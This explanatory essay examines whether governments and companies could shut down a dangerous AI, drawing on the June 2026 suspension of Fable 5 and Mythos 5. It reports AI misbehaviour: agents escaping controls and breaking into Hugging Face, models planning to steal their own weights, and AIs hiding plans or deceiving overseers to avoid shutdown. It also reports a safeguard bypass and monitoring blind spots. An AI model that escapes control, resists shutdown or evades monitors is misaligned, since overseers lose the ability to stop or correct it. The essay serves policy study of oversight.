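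### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The US government came closest to using such a switch in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend software against attack. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from both versions.

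After a US order, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users within hours. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) calls the effect a "global kill switch".

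The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic answered that much weaker models could do the same. On 26 June the government let Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and access returned on 1 July.

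The episode shows that a government can make a cooperative company withdraw a product quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anyone could stop every running copy. Customers' requests go to servers that hold the model's weights in memory. To withdraw the product, the company only has to refuse those requests, and it can leave the weights where they are. The order didn't cover Anthropic's American employees, and the company spent the suspension building and testing safeguards for Fable 5, which probably meant running the model.

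Refusing requests is enough if the danger is what customers might do with the model. But if the model might act on its own, the copies doing research inside the company matter as much as those serving customers. To stop them all, operators would have to end every program that uses the weights, at every company that hosts them, and then lock away or delete the stored files. Anthropic also offered Fable 5 through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so even this simple case probably involved several operators.

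### Noticing the need

A power meter shows how hard a data centre's chips are working, but not what they are working on. On the meter, a data centre full of AI agents breaking into banks would look much like one full of agents answering customers' emails. Operators therefore have to monitor what the agents are doing, and they increasingly use other AI systems to do it.

These monitors miss a lot. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test in which Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitoring ten times each. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 others. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the monitoring could catch ordinary misbehaviour at a different rate. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company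 has since fixed.

OpenAI tightened its procedures after its agents escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. When a monitor raises an alarm, staff must now pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Half an hour is still a long time for an AI, since a copy that writes 35 tokens a second produces about 47,000 words in that time. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

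*Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people would notice the danger too late, because an AI smarter than humans would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until nobody could stop it. It adds that AI companies have already seen models plan to steal their own weights, and that each time the companies found a reason to dismiss the incident, such as the test being unrealistic.

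The argument assumes that the AI has goals a shutdown would block, and that it can pursue them without leaving signs. If OpenAI is right about its monitor, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did leave signs. But this is evidence about 2026 models, and the supplement is about AI that understands its overseers better than they understand it.

Even when an attack is obvious, it may be unclear whether an AI is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises run by the research organisation RAND, in which participants played senior US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Shutting down data centres would be a very expensive mistake if the attackers were human.

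### Knowing every site

Large data centres are easier to find because they show up in satellite images while still under construction. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so a government could ask them where the chips went. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated how ready the technology is for such measures. "High" means there are no technical obstacles, and "low" means there is no working prototype.

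| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres periodically | High |
| Restricting what chips can do at the data centre, for example with off switches | High |
| Gathering AI chips into declared data centres | Medium |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Medium |
| Chips that prove their own location | Low |
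| Chips that enforce rules on their use | Low |
| Monitoring or limiting consumer computers | Low |

Barnett and colleagues think that shutting down an AI that runs only in data centres would be fairly straightforward technically. If it had spread to personal computers, they think finding it could be effectively impossible.

The sites that can train a leading model are the easiest to see. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible. One rack draws as much power as 120 homes, which would hardly stand out on a factory's electricity bill.

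A register of chips would have to be almost complete. If it covered 99.9% of the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025, the missing 3,400 would fill 47 racks, enough to run roughly 2,800 to 16,000 copies of a leading model. About 1,200 copies running nonstop would match the working hours of 5,000 AI researchers. Smuggling is a much bigger problem for controlling the running of models than for controlling training, because a rack takes only 72 chips, while training a model like Grok 4 within five months takes about 100,000 H100s.

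The smuggler would also need the weights, which are easier to hide than the hardware. They take up a few terabytes, so they fit on one hard drive, which uses no power when unplugged. An AI might also copy itself to machines that nobody has listed. If a developer publishes the weights, as Moonshot does, nobody can recall them. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so shutting down a closed model would keep its abilities out of circulation for only about four months, unless the government also restricted the publication of weights.

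### Authority over the sites

The June order worked within hours partly because Anthropic obeyed a directive it disagreed with. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department probably relied on export rules that let it impose a licence requirement immediately by letter. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. But these rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the department's use of export law unprecedented.

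Export law would also be an odd way to stop a copy that an American company runs for its own American staff. A control on the weights themselves might even backfire. Rozenshtein notes that it could bar Anthropic's foreign researchers from the model just when the company needed them to fix it.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that no US official, federal or state, could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI that had escaped its operator's control. If the companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. They give the example of a medium-sized firm that licenses a leading model, adapts it and runs it on rented machines. The model's developer has no control over that copy, so an order to the developer would not stop it.

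In July, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act to fill part of this gap. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) links the bill to the Hugging Face break-in.

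Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it unclear even who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

A model is easier to stop before its release, when fewer people have it. The Center for American Progress argues that the June order created a licensing system in practice, by enforcing a scheme under which companies were supposed to share new models voluntarily.

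None of this gives the United States authority over a foreign operator that already has the weights. The United States can put pressure on American cloud companies with sites abroad, but a foreign government may refuse to shut down even a large site, because it sees no danger or doesn't want to lose a useful AI over American concerns. If the two governments have no prior agreement, they would have to negotiate one during the emergency.

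### Cutting power or access in time

The people inside the building can act fastest. They can stop the programs, disconnect the network or turn off the machines. Colgan and colleagues arrange the available responses as a ladder:

1. The developer or operator detects the problem.
2. They disconnect the AI from networks and cancel its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the site.
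5. The government forces internet companies to disconnect the site.
6. The government or a utility cuts off power from the grid.

The last step, cutting the grid connection, is what most people imagine when they talk about pulling the plug, but it is among the least reliable. In two recent incidents, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Large sites can be especially hard to cut off this way because some, like Colossus 1, have generated part of their own power. Large sites are easy to find, but someone still has to get inside or persuade the operator to shut them down.

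Several of these steps could also fail together. If four independent safeguards each had a 10% chance of failing, all four would fail only once in 10,000 cases. But if one cause could defeat all of them, they could all fail as often as one time in ten. Colgan and colleagues argue that an AI working against its operators would try to create such a cause, for example by deceiving the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. Adding more safeguards of the same kind would then help much less than multiplying their failure rates suggests.

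If an AI had already spread around the world, the remaining options would be far worse. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three that the United States might attempt alone and at short notice.

Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer estimates that exposing the whole mainland US to a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and buildings might protect much of the equipment inside. The explosions could also wreck the power grid and look like the start of a nuclear war.

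Shutting down the internet would stop copies of the AI from coordinating, but would not remove them. It would also be very hard, because the internet has more than 1,500 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. The third option is to release other AI tools that hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computers. Vermeer finds this somewhat more promising but highly speculative, since the tools might escape control too.

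The study concludes that none of the three is reliable and that prevention is therefore essential. This strongly supports acting early, but it is weak evidence against unplugging a known data centre, because Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting a data centre's power. Vermeer thinks these would probably be better wherever authorities can identify the targets.

### Accepting the loss of service

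The June withdrawal caused little disruption compared with what a future one might cause. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's account, but it was three days old, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models kept working. A model that hospitals, banks and software companies had used for two years would be much harder to withdraw. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a sudden shutdown.

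The company would lose money as well. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement that companies are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue. Anthropic was earning $47 billion a year in May, so a complete shutdown would cost it almost $130 million a day. Governments also have reasons to hesitate. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the June order gave foreign customers a reason not to build on American AI. Rozenshtein thinks both sides wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole US industry.

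False alarms make the next shutdown harder to justify. If Anthropic is right that many other models could produce what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, Anthropic's customers lost access to the model for nearly three weeks with little gain in safety. An official who has to explain one unnecessary shutdown may wait longer before ordering another.

Concentrating computing in large sites makes this problem worse, because one building may run many models for many customers. Cutting the building's power to stop one model would stop them all. Shutting down a single model is less disruptive, especially if the company keeps an older one ready to replace it. Since July, Anthropic has used the older Opus 4.8 to answer requests that Fable 5's filter blocks, so users get a less capable model but keep the service. A replacement would have to be free of the fault that caused the shutdown, and nobody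 could assume that if the two models were trained in similar ways.

### Chips that need a licence to run

AI chips could shut down by default. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that work only with a valid operating licence. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre describes a version in which each licence covers a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip needs a new one. To switch off the AI, the authority would stop issuing licences, without having to find the building or persuade anyone inside it. This would also work on smuggled chips, provided the smuggler could not disable the licence check.

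If each licence covers a month's work, the AI may keep running for a month after the authority decides to stop it, but if it covers only an hour's, a fault in the licensing system could halt much of the world's AI within the hour. The system would also be an attractive target for hackers, and whoever ran it would have enormous power over other countries' economies. China, for example, would be unlikely to accept a system that only Washington controlled.

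People disagree about how close we are to having chips that enforce rules on their own use. Aguirre thinks the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version, because phones and some laptops use similar features to reject unapproved software. Barnett and colleagues give chips of this kind their lowest rating. Both could be right if a first version would stop an ordinary company but not a determined government or an AI that was very good at breaking into computers. Axios reports that the Center for a New American Security also thinks existing versions need strengthening against sophisticated attacks.

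Any new chip would also take years to replace the old ones. The roughly 47,000 racks from 2024 and 2025 will keep working without it, and each can run a leading model.

### Registers, caps and company rules

Aguirre would require developers to report any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10^18 FLOP/s. That speed is the maximum for about 1,000 H100s, or between five and six new racks. A register based on the speed threshold would include a team of AI researchers large enough to rival a big company's, but it could miss a leading model running on one rack.

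He also proposes two hard caps, which governments could adjust later. No system could use more than 10^27 FLOP in total, including training, to produce an output, or run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. In late 2026, the first cap would be very strict. Grok 4's training run used half of the allowance in 2025, and the outside estimate for Mythos is 30% above it. The second cap is much looser, because it equals the top speed of about 100,000 H100s, or 560 new racks, which could run tens of thousands of copies of a leading model.

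Aguirre intends the caps mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He accepts that a cap would have to be quite low to prevent AGI capable of serious disruption, and would use legal liability and safety licensing to address that risk. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would limit the computation used in training and track AI chips to check that countries complied.

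Barnett and colleagues also consider stopping all production of new AI chips. Chip factories are large, fragile and few, so rival countries could easily check that they had closed. Barnett and colleagues think this might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips. That seems optimistic, because if software efficiency kept tripling every year, existing chips would do a hundred times as much useful work after about four years. The delay could be much longer than that only if the chip shortage also slowed software research, which is plausible but uncertain.

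A cheaper measure is for companies to train models to accept being switched off. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, forbids models from pursuing self-preservation or evading shutdown. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it not to undermine people's ability to shut it down. Such rules could help with an agent that resists shutdown only in order to finish its task. They are less reassuring for an AI that has turned against its operators, because the training that included those rules would already have failed.

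### How falling hardware needs weaken fixed thresholds

Laws already use training computation to decide which models need special attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 FLOP. Both laws identify companies that a government would need to call in an emergency, though neither creates a way to switch a model off.

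A fixed threshold becomes less useful as software improves, because developers can reach the same ability with less computation. The table starts with a model that just reaches California's threshold. It shows how low the threshold would have to be to cover an equally capable model later, and how long one of today's racks would take to train that model at 40% of its top speed for 8-bit arithmetic.

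| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Threshold needed after 2 years | After 4 years | Training time on one rack after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | About 100 days |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 6 days |
| 10-fold | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 19 hours |

In the last row, the threshold falls far below the computation used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A threshold that low would cover a great many harmless models, but one left at 10^26 would miss the capable model. This is less of a problem for the first system to reach a new ability, because it will probably come from one of the largest training runs and so exceed any of these thresholds.

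Thresholds for running a model weaken in the same way. If better software reduces the computation for a task threefold a year, a task that needs 10^20 FLOP/s today, Aguirre's limit, will need only 10^18 in a little over four years and will no longer have to be reported under his rules.

Defenders of thresholds expect to adjust them. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and recommend changes. The state also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a test that better software doesn't make less effective. But a revenue test would miss a small laboratory, a foreign government or someone who stole a model.

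Regulators can also count more of the computation behind a model, because a small model that learned from a large one may need little training of its own. The EU's count includes the computation used to generate training data. Aguirre's includes the training of any AI that produced the data, so a small model trained on a very large model's output would still exceed the cap. To enforce this, an inspector would have to know where the training data came from, which a dishonest developer could hide.

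Aguirre acknowledges that caps will become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and that they could eventually apply to single chips. Computation might stop being a useful measure, and governments would then have to regulate models by what they can do. He defends the caps as a way to gain time. Barnett and colleagues would try to make the caps last longer by banning some research into more efficient AI, and they discuss tracking important researchers. They hope personal computers can stay exempt, but say this may be impossible if capable models have already spread or if dangerous AI comes to need very little computing power.
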